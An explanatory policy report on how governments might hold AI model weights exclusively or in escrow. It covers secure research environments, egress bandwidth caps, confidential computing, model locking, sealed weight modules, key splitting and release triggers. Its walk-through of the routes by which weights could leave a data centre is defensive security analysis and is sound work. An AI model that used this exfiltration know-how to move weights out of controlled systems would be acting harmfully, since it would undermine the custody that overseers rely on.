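Some states hold the only copy of a model because it was trained on confidential records. Health services and statistics offices let approved researchers work on such records inside secure research environments, which are computer systems that researchers can log in to but cannot take the records out of. When a researcher trains a model there, the weights are initially held on the state's system, and someone has to approve their release.

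Foresight is the largest example. Researchers at University College London and King's College London trained it to predict medical events, such as a diagnosis or a hospital admission, from the sequence of events in a patient's history. They trained the national version on de-identified records of about 57 million people in England. The training ran inside NHS England's Secure Data Environment, on computing infrastructure from Amazon Web Services and Databricks, and both the records and the model stayed there under NHS control.

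The researchers started from Llama 2, which Meta had published for anyone to download. The NHS had exclusive custody of the version trained on English patients' data, although it depended on commercial suppliers for the machines.

In 2025, NHS England paused a project that trained an AI model on family doctors' records, weeks after the researchers publicised it. The NHS had collected the records for research on Covid-19, which was also the project's stated purpose. But a joint committee of the British Medical Association and the Royal College of General Practitioners objected that nobody had consulted it, and questioned whether the permission to use the records covered this project. NHS England could halt the work with a single decision because the researchers had no copy to continue with elsewhere. It paused the project because doctors challenged its own handling of the data; the developers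 had not broken any promise.

Denmark's life2vec is a similar case. A team led from the Technical University of Denmark treated people's lives as sequences of events, such as a new job, a move or a diagnosis, and trained a model on them much as a developer trains a language model on sentences. The team used national registers covering about six million people to predict outcomes including early death. It worked inside Statistics Denmark's secure system, and when it described its results in 2023 it published its code but not the trained model. The model was therefore in exclusive custody, without public hosting. Websites soon appeared that claimed to offer life2vec's predictions to the public, and the researchers had to warn that these were fraudulent.

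### How a secure environment decides what may leave

Many British environments follow a framework called the Five Safes, which covers people, project, setting, data and outputs. The outputs part governs release. To take out a result, a researcher places the file in a holding area, often called an airlock, and staff check whether it could reveal anything about an individual. The check is fairly simple for a table of statistics. If a table shows that three people in a small town have a rare disease, staff can remove the figure or merge the town with its neighbours.

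A trained model is much harder to check, because it may have memorised parts of the records and nobody can find them by looking through the weights. Some simple kinds of model store training records as part of their design, so releasing the model releases those people's data. Checkers can test larger models by imitating an attacker. In a membership inference attack, for instance, the attacker gives the model a person's details and tries to tell from its response whether that person was in the training data. If the attack succeeds much more often than guessing would, releasing the model could reveal that someone was, say, a patient at a particular clinic.

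In 2022, GRAIMATTER, a British research project, recommended that researchers plan for a model's release from the start of a project and that staff test the finished model with simulated attacks. If the risk is too high, the researchers can retrain the model with stronger privacy protection, which may make it less accurate, or leave it inside and let approved users send it questions. The second option is exclusive custody with hosting, but the model's answers can also leak information, so someone has to check or limit them.

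These checks cover only personal information, so they would give an environment no reason to hold back a model trained on public web pages, however capable it was. A government that wanted to keep the example model could use the same procedure, including the holding area and staff approval of each file, but it would need a different rule for deciding what to release.

### Open models on public machines

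Public institutions also serve models whose weights anyone can download. Switzerland's Apertus is the clearest example. Two universities, EPFL and ETH Zurich, and the Swiss National Supercomputing Centre released it in September 2025 under the Apache 2.0 licence, in versions with 8 billion and 70 billion weights. They trained it on Alps, the centre's publicly funded supercomputer in Lugano. At two bytes per weight, the larger version takes up 140 gigabytes, so it fits on two 80-gigabyte chips.

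People without a suitable machine can use Apertus through the Public AI Inference Utility, a non-profit project that offers it through a website and an API, using computing power donated by national institutions and companies. Swisscom, a telecommunications company majority-owned by the Swiss state, provides it to business customers. Because several operators offer the model, not all of them public, users could move to another if one closed its service, or run the model themselves.

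Other public computing centres host models that companies have released. GWDG, the computing centre of the University of Göttingen and the Max Planck Society, runs a chat service for German researchers on its own machines. Argonne National Laboratory in the United States lets scientists send requests to open models on its computers. Both centres can choose which models to offer, keep users' requests on their own systems and continue running a model after its developer stops supporting it.

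### Where the state holds the only copy

| Model and place | Trained by | Other copies | Who can change it | Who can stop the state's copy | Arrangement |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| o3 on Venado | OpenAI | OpenAI's | OpenAI; the laboratory's rights are not public | The laboratory | Extra copy |
| Claude Gov on Pentagon networks | Anthropic | Anthropic's | Anthropic, by supplying a new model | The Pentagon | Extra copy |
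| Foresight in the NHS environment | University researchers | None known | Approved researchers, inside the environment | NHS England | Exclusive custody |
| life2vec at Statistics Denmark | University researchers | None known | Approved researchers, inside the environment | Statistics Denmark | Exclusive custody |
| Apertus on public and private services | Swiss public institutions | Anyone's who downloads it | Anyone, in their own copy | The operator of each service | Hosting of an open model |

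Only Foresight and life2vec meet the definition of exclusive custody. In both cases, the state controlled the data before training began and could have refused access. The developers were university researchers with no product to sell and no investors expecting one, and they could publish a paper without possessing the weights.

By contrast, a company that trained the example model on public chips would probably bring its own data and methods, and it would need the finished model to make money. OpenAI and Anthropic each supplied the US government with a copy of a model while keeping their own, and no leading commercial developer is publicly known to have handed over its only copy.

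## Can weights trained on a public supercomputer be kept from leaving it?

A government can make it hard for a developer to take a trained model off a public supercomputer if the controls are in place before training starts, but it cannot prove afterwards that no one took a copy. The most mature tools protect a finished model while it answers requests. Training is harder to protect, because that is when the developer's engineers work most closely with the weights.

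### Why custody has to begin before training

Most research on securing weights is about how a company can protect its own model from thieves. Under exclusive custody, the government has to keep the weights from the company that trained them. On an ordinary allocation of public computing, the developer's engineers log in, start the training run and can read the files it writes. If the government imposed custody on the last day of training, it would have to take the engineers' word that nobody had kept a checkpoint from the previous three months.

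Engineers have good reasons to handle weights. They restart crashed runs from checkpoints, and when a model stops improving, they load a recent version on a few spare chips to look for the fault. Either job can unintentionally leave a copy behind. According to *Security*, a talk published by the research organisation FAR.AI, AI companies sometimes still keep weights on researchers' own hardware and laptops.

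Before it grants computing time, the government therefore has to decide which machines may hold readable weights, who may log in to them and what may leave them. The researchers who built Foresight and life2vec worked in secure environments that already had such rules to protect confidential records, whereas commercial developers are used to taking their results with them.

### From the first checkpoint to the public service

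Before the example model reaches its first user, copies of it will have appeared in many places, all for ordinary reasons.

| Stage | What happens to the weights | Where a copy can appear |
|---|---|---|
| Pre-training | Software spreads them over 20,000 chips and saves regular checkpoints | Chip memory and the storage system |
| Debugging | Engineers reload a checkpoint to find a fault | Test machines and saved crash reports |
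| Backup | The computing centre duplicates checkpoints in case its storage fails | A second storage system or another site |
| Testing | The developer and outside testers question the model | The machines that run the tests |
| Post-training | Engineers train the model further, often in several variants | Storage, with a complete model for each variant |
| Preparation for service | Engineers make smaller versions that run on fewer chips | Storage and the machines that do the conversion |
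| Public service | Each group of serving chips loads the model | Every such group, and any standby machines |
| Retirement | Technicians replace drives and archive old versions | Discarded drives and archives |

Saving a checkpoint every six hours would produce more than 400 during pre-training alone. Custody has to cover all of them, including the late ones, which would be nearly as good as the finished base model.

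Keeping the weights on the supercomputer would require rules as strict as those for the enclaves in the *SL5 Standard for AI Security*, which is still a preliminary draft. Even research into a model's inner workings must happen inside the enclaves, staff must test and sign all code before it is used there, and two people must approve critical operations. The draft was written for companies protecting their own models from foreign states. A government would have to apply the same rules to the developer's engineers and have its own staff approve their code.

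Waiting for an official to approve repairs would slow the work down. If the example model's run stopped because of a software fault, 20,000 chips at $2 an hour would stand idle at a cost of $40,000 an hour. An eight-hour wait for approval would cost $320,000. The government would need reviewers on call day and night who understood the developer's code well enough to judge it.

### Limits on outgoing data

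A second line of defence is to make the exit slow. Weights are large files, so a cap on how fast data can leave the building limits how quickly anyone can remove them. A file of *S* bytes takes 8*S*/*r* seconds to leave over a connection that carries *r* bits per second. The example model's two terabytes come to 16 trillion bits:

| Limit on outgoing data | Full model (16 bits per weight) | Compressed to 4 bits per weight | Compressed to 1 bit per weight |
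|---|---|---|---|
| 10 gigabits per second | 27 minutes | 7 minutes | Under 2 minutes |
| 100 megabits per second | 44 hours | 11 hours | 3 hours |
| 1 megabit per second | 185 days | 46 days | 12 days |

Developers routinely compress models by storing the weights at lower precision, so that a model fits on fewer chips. For example, Asad and Grunseid (2026), in *Benchmarking Confidential Computing Performance on NVIDIA Blackwell GPUs*, ran a model with 229 billion weights in a 4-bit format. Using one bit per weight would probably make the model noticeably worse, but a worse copy may still be worth having. A government should therefore base its limit on the smallest version the developer would find useful, which could be a fraction of the original's size.

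A cap is attractive because it works whatever route data takes inside the data centre. If only 10 gigabytes leave, nobody can have taken more than 10 gigabytes of anything, as *Haiku to Opus in Just 10 bits* (2026) points out. Anthropic has used what it calls "preliminary egress bandwidth controls" on its own systems since 2025. If a cap makes copying the weights take many months, the model may lose much of its commercial value before the copy is complete, but a delay of 12 days only gives the centre's staff time to notice.

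*Risk Sources and Risk Management Measures in Support of Standards* (2024) stresses that the cap works only if it applies to all outgoing connections from every place that stores the weights. IAPS's *Accelerating AI Data Center Security* extends this to the separate networks that technicians use to manage the machines. Drives that people carry out of the building need their own checks.

Public supercomputers are poorly suited to keeping weights from leaving. Many research groups share them, and scientists often need to move large results to their own laboratories. The example model would need a separate section of the machine, with its own storage and a limited outbound connection. Official guidance is also at an early stage. Only in July did NIST, the US standards agency, publish the first public draft of its *AI Data Center Security Analysis* (2026), which draws on experience with supercomputers.

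### What a narrow exit gets in the way of

A public service has to send its answers over the same connection that could carry the weights out. Models write in tokens, which are words or parts of words that take up about four bytes each. A connection of 1 megabit per second carries about 31,000 tokens a second, or 2.7 million answers of 1,000 tokens each day. A national service that gave 10 million such answers a day would need almost four times that capacity, which is enough to send out the full two-terabyte model in 50 days.

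Whether a cap is practical therefore depends on how much data a model writes compared with the size of its weights. In *Preventing model exfiltration with upload limits*, Greenblatt (2024) argued that these amounts could be similar for a company's most capable model. Greenblatt estimated a roughly 25% chance that a cap could cheaply stop anyone from extracting the weights without physically entering the data centre. In a later comment, Greenblatt found the idea somewhat less compelling because developers had begun to favour smaller models.

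The operator can make it harder for the weights to leave by compressing the answers, because text generally compresses better than weights. In Greenblatt's scheme, both ends of the connection have a weaker model that predicts the next token, so the data centre only needs to send what that model could not predict. In the optimistic case this takes a tenth of a bit per token, and 10 million answers a day would fit into 125 megabytes. At that rate, even the 4-bit version of the example model would take 11 years to leave. *Haiku to Opus in Just 10 bits* goes further and suggests that the strongest models should only answer short questions from a less capable model outside the data centre, which would then write the full reply.

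Other legitimate work is harder to squeeze through:

- **Research on the model's inner workings.** If researchers record 10,000 internal numbers of two bytes each for every token, a million tokens produce 20 gigabytes. At 1 megabit per second, that takes 44 hours to send, so the analysis has to happen inside.
- **Generating training text.** OpenEuroLLM won its large award on Leonardo for this purpose. A trillion tokens of text take up about four terabytes, twice the size of the example model.
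- **Training at several sites.** The *SL5 Standard for AI Security* forbids direct network links between enclaves and requires staff to move larger transfers on encrypted drives. It concedes that training spread over distant data centres may prove infeasible under this rule.

A government could allow exceptions for such work, but each one makes it easier to take the weights out. A developer allowed to export four terabytes of generated text can remove more data than the model's weights take up, so someone has to check what is in the files.

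### Encrypted weights and a separate key-holder

A cap on outgoing data slows down somebody who already has readable weights. Encryption can stop most people at the computing centre from ever having them. The usual method is confidential computing, in which a protected part of the hardware decrypts the weights, uses them and keeps them hidden from the rest of the machine. It works in five steps:

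1. The chip maker builds a secret signing key into each chip.
2. When the machine starts, the hardware computes a fingerprint of the software it has loaded and signs it. This is attestation.
3. A key-holder, such as a government agency or an independent trustee, checks that the signature comes from a genuine chip and that the fingerprint is on a list of approved software.
4. If both are in order, the key-holder sends the decryption key over a connection that ends inside the protected hardware.
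5. The hardware decrypts the weights and runs the model. The centre's operators can start and stop the machine, but they see only encrypted data.

The method is commercially available for finished models and can run with little loss of speed. Asad and Grunseid, who work at the company Confidential.ai, compared identical machines with the protection on and off. The protection reduced the model's output speed by 1% to 3% with well-configured software and by 30% to 40% with unsuitable settings. They measured only speed and did not test whether the protection would withstand an attack.

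The protected mode slows training more because the chips exchange far more data, all of which the hardware has to encrypt. On one machine with eight chips, Asad and Grunseid found that training took 10% to 13% longer in the standard number format. The example model would need 2,500 such machines. If the same overhead applied, its 104-day run would last up to 118 days and use up to $13 million more in computing. The true overhead could well be higher, because the protected mode also blocks direct transfers between the memory of chips in different machines, and Asad and Grunseid did not measure that effect.

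Newer hardware protects larger groups of chips. Nvidia's Vera Rubin system, which went into full production in 2026, extends confidential computing across a rack of 72 chips, according to NVIDIA's *Confidential AI Solutions*. One rack could serve the example model, but training it on 20,000 chips would take about 278 racks. The programme of the CC Summit (2026), an industry conference, still described it as a challenge to attest dozens of chips as a single trusted system.

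A more basic problem for custody than speed is that attestation shows which program is running, but not whether it is safe. The developer writes the training program, and every training program needs a way to save the weights. The government therefore has to read the code closely enough to know where the saved files go and who can open them, and reread it after each change. According to the *SL5 Standard for AI Security*, current chips also cannot stop someone from combining individually approved operations that together expose the weights.

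The developer's engineers would also lose detailed profiling, which they use to find out why a program runs slowly. The protected mode turns it off because the measurements could reveal what is in memory.

Commercial confidential computing is not claimed to withstand physical attacks, according to the SL5 draft. This is a small problem for a government that owns the building and keeps the developer's staff out of the machine room, but a bigger one for a developer that has agreed to shared keys, because the government physically controls the chips and could try to bypass the developer's veto. Both sides also have to trust the chip maker. *Crypto x AI, AI x Crypto* (2026), a survey, describes commercial services of this kind as joint products of hardware vendors and cloud operators.

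*AI Security Priorities* (Gekker, Steratore and colleagues, 2026), which draws on interviews and a workshop with specialists from industry and government, reports that current projects focus mainly on inference. Training pipelines, including checkpoints that represent months of computing, have had much less attention. Chips from different makers also lack a common standard for attestation, so a public centre with mixed hardware would need several systems. *Confidential Computing for AI Workloads* (elsiejang1) observes that the weights would be only as secure as the weakest chip they ran on.

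### Locking the model during training

Model locking would close the gap between training and service by encrypting checkpoints by default, starting with the first. In the version Al Ramiah and colleagues describe, a secure processor controls everything that enters or leaves each AI chip. During the example model's run, each of the 20,000 chips would work on its part of the weights in readable form. The secure processor would encrypt each part before it left the chip, so each two-terabyte checkpoint in storage would be unreadable.

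The developer could still train and test the model on approved chips. An engineer who copied the files couldn't use them without the oversight body's key, so nobody would have to monitor every drive in the building.

*Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees for AI Compute* (Petrie, Aarne and colleagues, 2025) proposes hardware that could keep weights from leaving a public supercomputer. Each AI chip and its secure processor would sit in a sealed enclosure that wipes the secret keys if anyone tampers with it. The processor could encrypt weights so that only certain other devices could decrypt them. A government might then let 30 chips at a public hosting centre decrypt the weights, and no others. This could also reassure the developer, because the centre could run the model but not extract it.

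Nobody can buy such a system yet. Petrie and colleagues are confident that some version is feasible, but they list several unsolved technical problems and expect early versions to compromise on security. Al Ramiah and colleagues cite an estimate of one to five years for model locking and say it requires adapted chips. *The Open-Weight Paradox* (2026) finds that most hardware doesn't have full control built into the chip. A government that bought a supercomputer this year would therefore have to keep custody of the weights without such a system, probably for the machine's whole working life unless someone could retrofit the chips.

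Even with better chips, locking would not restrain the developer on the machines where it trains and tests the model. A developer allowed to run unlimited tests there already has much of the benefit of owning the model.

### Secure weight modules

A secure weight module would go further and put the weights in a sealed device that only runs the model. It would take requests and return answers, but have no command for reading the weights. Gekker and colleagues describe a design that keeps the weights in a write-once store, separate from the memory used for requests and answers. The device would have no operating system, which removes much of the software that an attacker could exploit in a confidential computing system. Before anyone loaded a model, the device would use attestation to show that it was genuine and correctly set up.

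Gekker and colleagues estimate that a complete module is several years away from production. The firms leading the work on tamper resistance expect that protection against the most capable states will take 18 months to four years. Designers also have to decide who creates and holds the keys. In confidential computing the chip maker does both by default, which a government might not accept for a model it claims to control.

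The module would protect a model only after someone had loaded the weights into it. The example model would still have to go through pre-training, debugging and post-training on ordinary chips, and a developer could have kept a checkpoint from any of those stages. *Model-Native Computing Architecture* (2026) also describes an even more permanent method, in which a manufacturer builds a model's weights into the silicon itself, but it has the same weakness because the factory first needs the weights as a file.

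For governments that only want to protect a finished model, RAND's *Highly Secure Inference Data Centers* (2026) describes a design that RAND says engineers can build today with proven technology. It combines data diodes, which let data pass in only one direction, with fixed software and tight restrictions on who may enter. RAND recommends such centres for national security and emergency response, but accepts that the restrictions make them unsuitable for most other uses. They would probably be too rigid for a public hosting service that updated its model every few weeks.

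Sealed hardware doesn't prevent distillation, in which a developer with access to the public service trains another model on its outputs. Gekker and colleagues call this an open problem for many uses of AI.

### Why nobody can prove that no other copy exists

A government can check that it has the weights by running them. It can't test whether the developer also has a copy, because copying a file leaves the original unchanged. Developers could publish proofs of retention, which show that someone still holds a file, but no one has a way to prove that someone doesn't hold it.

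The best available substitute is for the computing centre to record every machine that has held readable weights since the first day of training, and every file that has left the centre. If the records are sound, they show that no copy left by a route the centre was watching, but they cannot rule out a route that nobody knew about. Attestation, in which a chip reports what it is running, has the same limit because it does not cover machines outside the scheme.

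Searching the developer's premises would not rule out a copy either, because the example model fits on a single hard drive, which inspectors could easily miss. Even if the developer admitted to having a copy and deleted it in front of them, inspectors would not know whether there were others.

Better hardware could make the history of where the weights have been more convincing. *The Open-Weight Paradox* discusses anti-cloning guarantees, which stop anyone from secretly copying a protected model when it moves between machines. If these were in place from the start of training, a government could reasonably say that no readable copy had left the supercomputer, provided that the chips had no flaws and the reviewers had missed nothing in the code.

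Without them, the government might not learn of a breach until the copied weights turned up. Al Ramiah and colleagues suggest watching the models that known laboratories release, since an unauthorised release would be clear evidence of a breach. A developer that used its copy privately, for instance to produce training data for its next model, would leave much less evidence.

### What the developer keeps

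Even if the weights never left the supercomputer, the developer would still have most of what it needed to create them. It wrote the training code and normally has the original on its own systems. It also has the training data, unless the state supplied it, and the results of the small experiments it ran before asking for a supercomputer. Its engineers know which settings worked and which wasted their time.

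A government can't lock up this knowledge as it can a file. Brass-Gershovich, Steratore and colleagues (2026), in *Securing AI Algorithmic Insights*, find that it is spread across code, documents, messages and people's memories, and that a brief conversation or a glance at a screen can be enough to pass some of it on. Protecting it against the most capable states could require isolated buildings and restrictions on travel and remote work. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues were writing about organisations that want to keep their own secrets, but when a government has custody of a model's weights, the knowledge belongs to the developer. The developer's engineers take it with them when the computing time runs out, which makes it easier to build a similar model elsewhere.

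## How would a weight escrow work?

In a weight escrow, an agent holds a second copy of the model until a release trigger occurs. Software companies and their customers have used similar arrangements for decades. Their experience suggests that storing the file is easy, but that it is harder to deposit everything needed to run it and to agree on when the agent should hand it over.

### What happened with software escrow

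In software escrow, a supplier deposits its source code (the instructions that programmers write and edit) with an independent agent and updates the deposit periodically. If the supplier fails, the agent gives the code to the customer, who can then maintain the software (Escode, *What is Source Code Escrow?*, 2024). Escode, a British escrow agent, has over 9,000 customers, according to TDR Capital (2026), the investment firm that bought it in May.

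Escrow sometimes works as intended. Trans World Entertainment, an American music retailer, bought 12,000 listening kiosks running software from a tiny start-up called Fullplay, and asked Fullplay to put the code in escrow. Fullplay later filed for bankruptcy, but Trans World got the code and kept the kiosks running, according to Business 2.0's *Keeping your source code safe* (2006). Escode's *IDG research*, an interview about the US company Iron Mountain's escrow business, describes a publishing company that obtained a failed start-up's code and hired some of its engineers to continue the work.

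No good public figures show how often software escrow releases happen or how many end with working software. Mezrich (2001), in *Source Code Escrow*, argued that escrow might be unnecessary, partly because releases were infrequent. Releases become more common in economic downturns. In early 2009, during the financial crisis, releases by the British agent NCC more than tripled from a year earlier, according to SCL's *Shoring-up Escrow* (2009), which does not give the underlying number. Bankruptcy was once the main cause of releases, but by 2018 it was a lack of support from the supplier, according to Escode's *Please Release my Escrow* (2021).

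Deposits are often incomplete. In 2007 Iron Mountain found that 97.4% of the deposits sent to it for analysis were incomplete and that 74% of those it examined needed the developer's help to compile into a working program. Iron Mountain's *Results of CIO Survey Demonstrate Importance of Technology Escrow Verification* (2009) put the figures at 66% incomplete and 92% needing help. Iron Mountain sold verification services, so it had a reason to publicise bad results, and customers may have sent in the deposits they already doubted. Even so, a rate of 66% would be alarming for a government that relied on escrow. Typical faults include missing build instructions and encrypted files without their passwords, according to Escode's *Why Software Escrow Needs More Than Just Storage*.

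Escrow is harder still for software that runs on the supplier's own servers, because the customer has never operated it. Law firm Lowenstein Sandler's *Source Code Escrow Agreements Are Reaching for the Cloud* describes traditional source-code escrow as insufficient for such services. Most leading AI models reach users through such services.

### What the developer would have to deposit

Weights need no compiling, but they are useless without several other things:

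| Part of the deposit | What it does | What happens without it |
|---|---|---|
| Weights | Store what the model has learned | There is no model to run |
| Tokenizer | Converts text into the numbered tokens the model reads, and back again | The model produces nonsense |
| Architecture and inference code | Define how to combine the weights and spread the work over many chips | Engineers have to reconstruct the design |
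| Configuration | Sets the number format, the standing instructions and the layout of each request | The model runs but may behave differently |
| Safety filters | Check requests and answers, often with separate small models | The government's service lacks protections that the developer's had |
| Documentation | Lists the chips, software versions and start-up steps | Engineers lose time finding out by trial and error |

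A weight escrow could easily omit the filters that run alongside the model. *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025) lists such auxiliary models among the things a developer should protect, along with the weights and the architecture. Other safeguards are built into the weights, as Gekker and colleagues point out, so a government would receive those automatically, including any refusals it did not want.

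SCL's *Investing in business continuity* (2003) suggests a catch-all clause requiring the supplier to deposit whatever a reasonably skilled programmer would need to understand and maintain the software. It also suggests that the supplier promise the code contains no lock or "time bomb". For the example model, the clause could require everything a competent engineer would need to serve it on a named type of machine. The agent could then test whether the developer had complied. The agreement should also cover any software from other companies that the government would need permission to use.

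This deposit would be enough to run the model and make modest changes, such as training it on a hospital's style of writing notes. A government that wanted to continue the developer's own training programme would need much more:

- the base model and other late checkpoints
- the training code and settings
- the training data, or a detailed record of it
- the examples and scoring models used in post-training
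- the developer's internal tests
- the optimiser state, a running record of recent adjustments that the training software uses to calculate the next ones

With Adam, a widely used training method, the optimiser state and a high-precision copy of the weights typically take up 12 bytes per weight. For the example model, that is 12 terabytes, six times the size of the weights alone. Engineers can restart training without the optimiser state, though less smoothly.

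A developer would resist depositing the second list much more strongly than the first, because it contains the knowledge needed to build the developer's next model. The first list is enough for a tax office that needs the same model to work for another year while it finds a replacement.

### How the agent would check the deposit

The first check uses hashes (file fingerprints). The developer sends a signed list of hashes with the files, and the agent recalculates them. If the agent's computer reads two gigabytes a second, it can check the example model in about 17 minutes. A match shows that the files arrived intact, and a match in a later check shows that nobody has altered them since. But a developer could deposit two terabytes of random numbers with correct hashes, so the agent also has to run the model.

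For that test, the agent's staff should start with an empty machine and follow only the deposited instructions, without calling the developer. Thirty chips at $2 an hour each cost $1,440 for a day, a tiny fraction of the cost of the $100 million training run. If the developer does not want the agent to see the weights, the test could run in a secure enclave, as in the GPT-2 trial that *Enabling External Scrutiny of AI Systems with Privacy-Enhancing Technologies* describes.

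The agent then gives the model a fixed set of benchmark questions several times. Many models generate text partly at random, so scores vary between runs. With 1,000 questions and an average of 80% correct, the score can easily shift by a point or two. The parties need to agree in advance on how much variation to accept, and the agent should keep the results with the hashes for comparison after a release.

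### Is it the model the developer sells?

A deposit can pass all these tests and still be an old or inferior version. The simplest check is to buy access to the developer's commercial service through an ordinary account, ask it and the deposited model the same questions, and compare the answers. An ordinary account matters because a developer that recognised the tester could use the deposited version for the tester's requests alone.

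Small differences between the escrowed model and the one the developer serves would not prove cheating. The developer may serve a compressed version to use fewer chips, and even identical weights can give slightly different answers on different hardware. Two successive versions can have nearly the same benchmark score, so it helps to compare the probabilities each model gives to possible next words, if the service reveals those probabilities.

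Cryptography could provide stronger evidence. *Verifiable evaluations of machine learning models using zkSNARKs* (South, Camuto and colleagues, 2024) describes a system in which the developer publishes a hash of its secret weights. A customer can later challenge an answer, and the developer must prove mathematically, without revealing the weights, that a model with that hash could have produced it. If the developer answered 5% of requests with a different model, 60 random challenges would have about a 95% chance (1 − 0.95⁶⁰) of catching it.

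South and colleagues tested the method only on small models. A language model needs a separate proof for each token, so proving a single long answer from the example model would probably take far too much computation. Attestation could link the deposit to the commercial service with less computation, if the developer's chips supported it.

A government might also want to check that the deposited weights came from the training run it paid for. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* suggests rerunning a small section of the training record in a trusted data centre to see whether it produces the same weights. It estimates that this method is one to six years away, and warns that a different record might lead to the same weights. In *Trustless Audits without Revealing Data or Models*, Waiwitlikhit, Stoica and colleagues (2024) produced mathematical proofs of training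 for small image classifiers and recommender systems. Proving a training step on a single image took 47.5 seconds even at the lowest precision they tested.

The agent has to repeat all these checks whenever the developer updates its model. Software suppliers sometimes make one deposit and never replace it. SCL advises customers to ask for both the current version and the one before it, in case the newest has errors. A stricter rule would bar the developer from selling a new version until the agent had confirmed its hash and test results. This might delay each launch by a few days, which could bother the developer more than the storage required. Twelve versions of the example model would take up only 24 terabytes.

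### Splitting the key between five holders

Rivals and foreign states might want to steal the AI weights that an escrow agent holds. Waiwitlikhit and colleagues observe that the two sides often have no third party they both trust with trade secrets. One solution is to encrypt the weights and split the key, so that the agent cannot read the file it stores.

The Israeli cryptographer Adi Shamir published the best-known t-of-n scheme for splitting a key in 1979. It relies on the fact that two points determine a straight line and three determine a parabola. If the key is the height of a parabola at zero, and each holder gets one other point on the curve, any three holders can work out the key.

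Suppose the key is 42. To keep the numbers small, all the arithmetic uses remainders after division by 97, a prime number. The developer picks two random numbers, here 11 and 7, and forms the curve

*f*(*x*) = 42 + 11*x* + 7*x*²

It then calculates five shares:

| Share | Possible holder | Value |
|---|---|---|
| *f*(1) | The ministry that paid for the computing | 60 |
| *f*(2) | The national AI safety institute | 92 |
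| *f*(3) | The escrow agent | 41 |
| *f*(4) | A trustee appointed by a court | 4 |
| *f*(5) | The developer | 78 |

The formula for holders 1, 2 and 3 is 3*f*(1) − 3*f*(2) + *f*(3). That gives 180 − 276 + 41 = −55, and adding 97 gives 42. For holders 3, 4 and 5, the multipliers are 10, −15 and 6, which give 410 − 60 + 468 = 818. Dividing 818 by 97 leaves a remainder of 42 again.

The ministry and the institute cannot find the key by themselves. From their two values they can work out only that the agent's share is one less than the key. The key could be 10 and the share 9, or the key 80 and the share 79, and all 97 possible keys remain equally likely. A real key has 256 bits, so the prime is much larger, but each share is still only about 32 bytes long and fits on a sheet of paper.

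With these five holders, the two government bodies need one more share to open the deposit. The developer cannot block a release unless two others also refuse, and the key can still be recovered if any two shares are lost. The protection depends on who controls the holders. If the escrow agent were a state-owned company, the government might control three shares and could then open the deposit whenever it liked. Forethought's *An international project to develop AGI* proposes encrypting the project's weights and distributing parts among the founding member states.

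The developer is the natural choice to create the key because it already has the weights. But it could hand out faulty key shares, by mistake or deliberately, so the holders should rehearse recovery by rebuilding the key on an isolated machine, decrypting the deposit and then wiping the machine.

### Which events should trigger a release?

A good release trigger is one that an outsider can confirm from a record. Four likely triggers for the example model differ widely on that test:

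| Event | A wording that someone can check | Proof | Room for dispute |
|---|---|---|---|
| Missed safety duty | The developer sells a new version without first depositing a report from a named tester | The agent's log and the date of sale | What counts as a new version; whether the tests were good enough |
| Insolvency | A court opens insolvency proceedings | The court's order | Little about the event itself |
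| Sale abroad | A foreign buyer acquires more than half of the voting shares | Company filings | Minority stakes, licences and sales of the weights alone |
| Withdrawal of service | Public hospitals cannot use the model for 72 hours in a row | An independent monitor | Who caused the outage |

Insolvency is the clearest trigger for releasing the weights, although insolvency law may limit what the government can do afterwards. It can also come too late, after the engineers have left. SCL mentions an earlier warning, when the supplier's cash falls below a set amount, but the government would need regular access to the supplier's accounts to use it.

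The internet's naming system already uses a measured outage to trigger a handover. When a registry (the operator of a domain ending such as .com) is failing, ICANN, the body that coordinates domain names, can transfer the ending to a standby operator. It did so with .nowruz in July 2024, after the registry's data service passed an emergency threshold for downtime (ICANN, 2024).

A badly worded withdrawal trigger could let a government cause the event that releases the weights to it. Third Way's *Check Before Launch* describes the US government's export-control directive of June 2026. If an escrow agreement had entitled the government to the weights of Anthropic's Fable 5 after any withdrawal of service, that directive would have let it claim them. The agreement should exclude withdrawals that the beneficiary caused.

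A foreign government would have the opposite worry, that an American order might stop both the service and the release, so it would want the deposit outside the United States. Microsoft has made a similar promise to its European cloud customers. It will keep backup copies of its code in Switzerland and give European partners the legal right to use them if a court makes it suspend services, according to ITPro's *Microsoft says it’ll protect EU cloud customers from shutdown demands*.

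The safety trigger is the hardest to word well. If the trigger is "fails to test adequately", experts are likely to argue over whether it has been met. "Fails to deposit a report" is easy to prove, but even a poor report would meet the requirement. Naming the tester and the tests in advance helps, though the list will need frequent revision as models gain new abilities.

### A contested release, step by step

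Suppose the developer of the example model starts selling a new version without the required test report. The arbitration and installation periods below are assumptions, but the notice period and the agent's role follow commercial practice, as described in Escode's *What you Need to Know about the Software Escrow Release Process* (2021) and the Iron Mountain interview.

1. **Day 0.** The ministry sends the agent a written notice naming the trigger, and the agent forwards it to the developer.
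2. **Day 14.** On the last of its ten business days, the developer objects in writing. It argues that the release was a minor update and needed no report. Had it stayed silent, the agent would have released the deposit automatically.
3. **Days 14 to 74.** The agent does not decide who is right. It waits for joint instructions or an order from an arbitrator or judge. After 60 days, an arbitrator finds for the ministry.
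4. **Day 75.** The ministry, the safety institute and the trustee combine their shares and decrypt the deposit. The agent checks the hashes.
5. **Days 75 to 85.** Engineers copy the files to a public computing centre, set up the software, load the model on 30 chips and repeat the benchmark tests. If the scores fall within the agreed tolerance, the service opens.

By then, a developer that updated its model every four weeks would have sold three more versions. The ministry may never receive them, because a commercial escrow agreement normally ends once the escrow agent releases the deposit.

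Software escrow releases the deposit automatically if the supplier doesn't respond because it was designed for suppliers that have gone out of business. A developer accused of breaking a safety promise is still in business and can contest the release. The ministry could ask for the deposit immediately and be required to return it if it lost the arbitration, but the developer could not prove that the ministry had kept no copy.

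Preparation can shorten the last step. ICANN's *Registry Operators* lists three organisations already contracted to take over a registry's five critical functions in an emergency. In 2023 one of them was due to take over .desi, which had nearly 1,900 domain names, at the request of the company that ran it, according to ICANN's *DESI to be Placed in the Emergency Back-End Registry Operator Program* (2023). A government could pay a public computing centre to rehearse with each new version of the model. Serving the whole country would take many more than 30 chips, so the contract would also have to reserve them.

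### The Clipper chip

The best-known government escrow scheme, the Clipper chip, failed. The Clinton administration announced it in April 1993, and the National Security Agency designed it to encrypt telephone calls while leaving the police a way to listen. Each chip had its own secret key, which the government split into two parts. NIST held one and the Treasury Department the other, and the police needed legal authority to obtain both.

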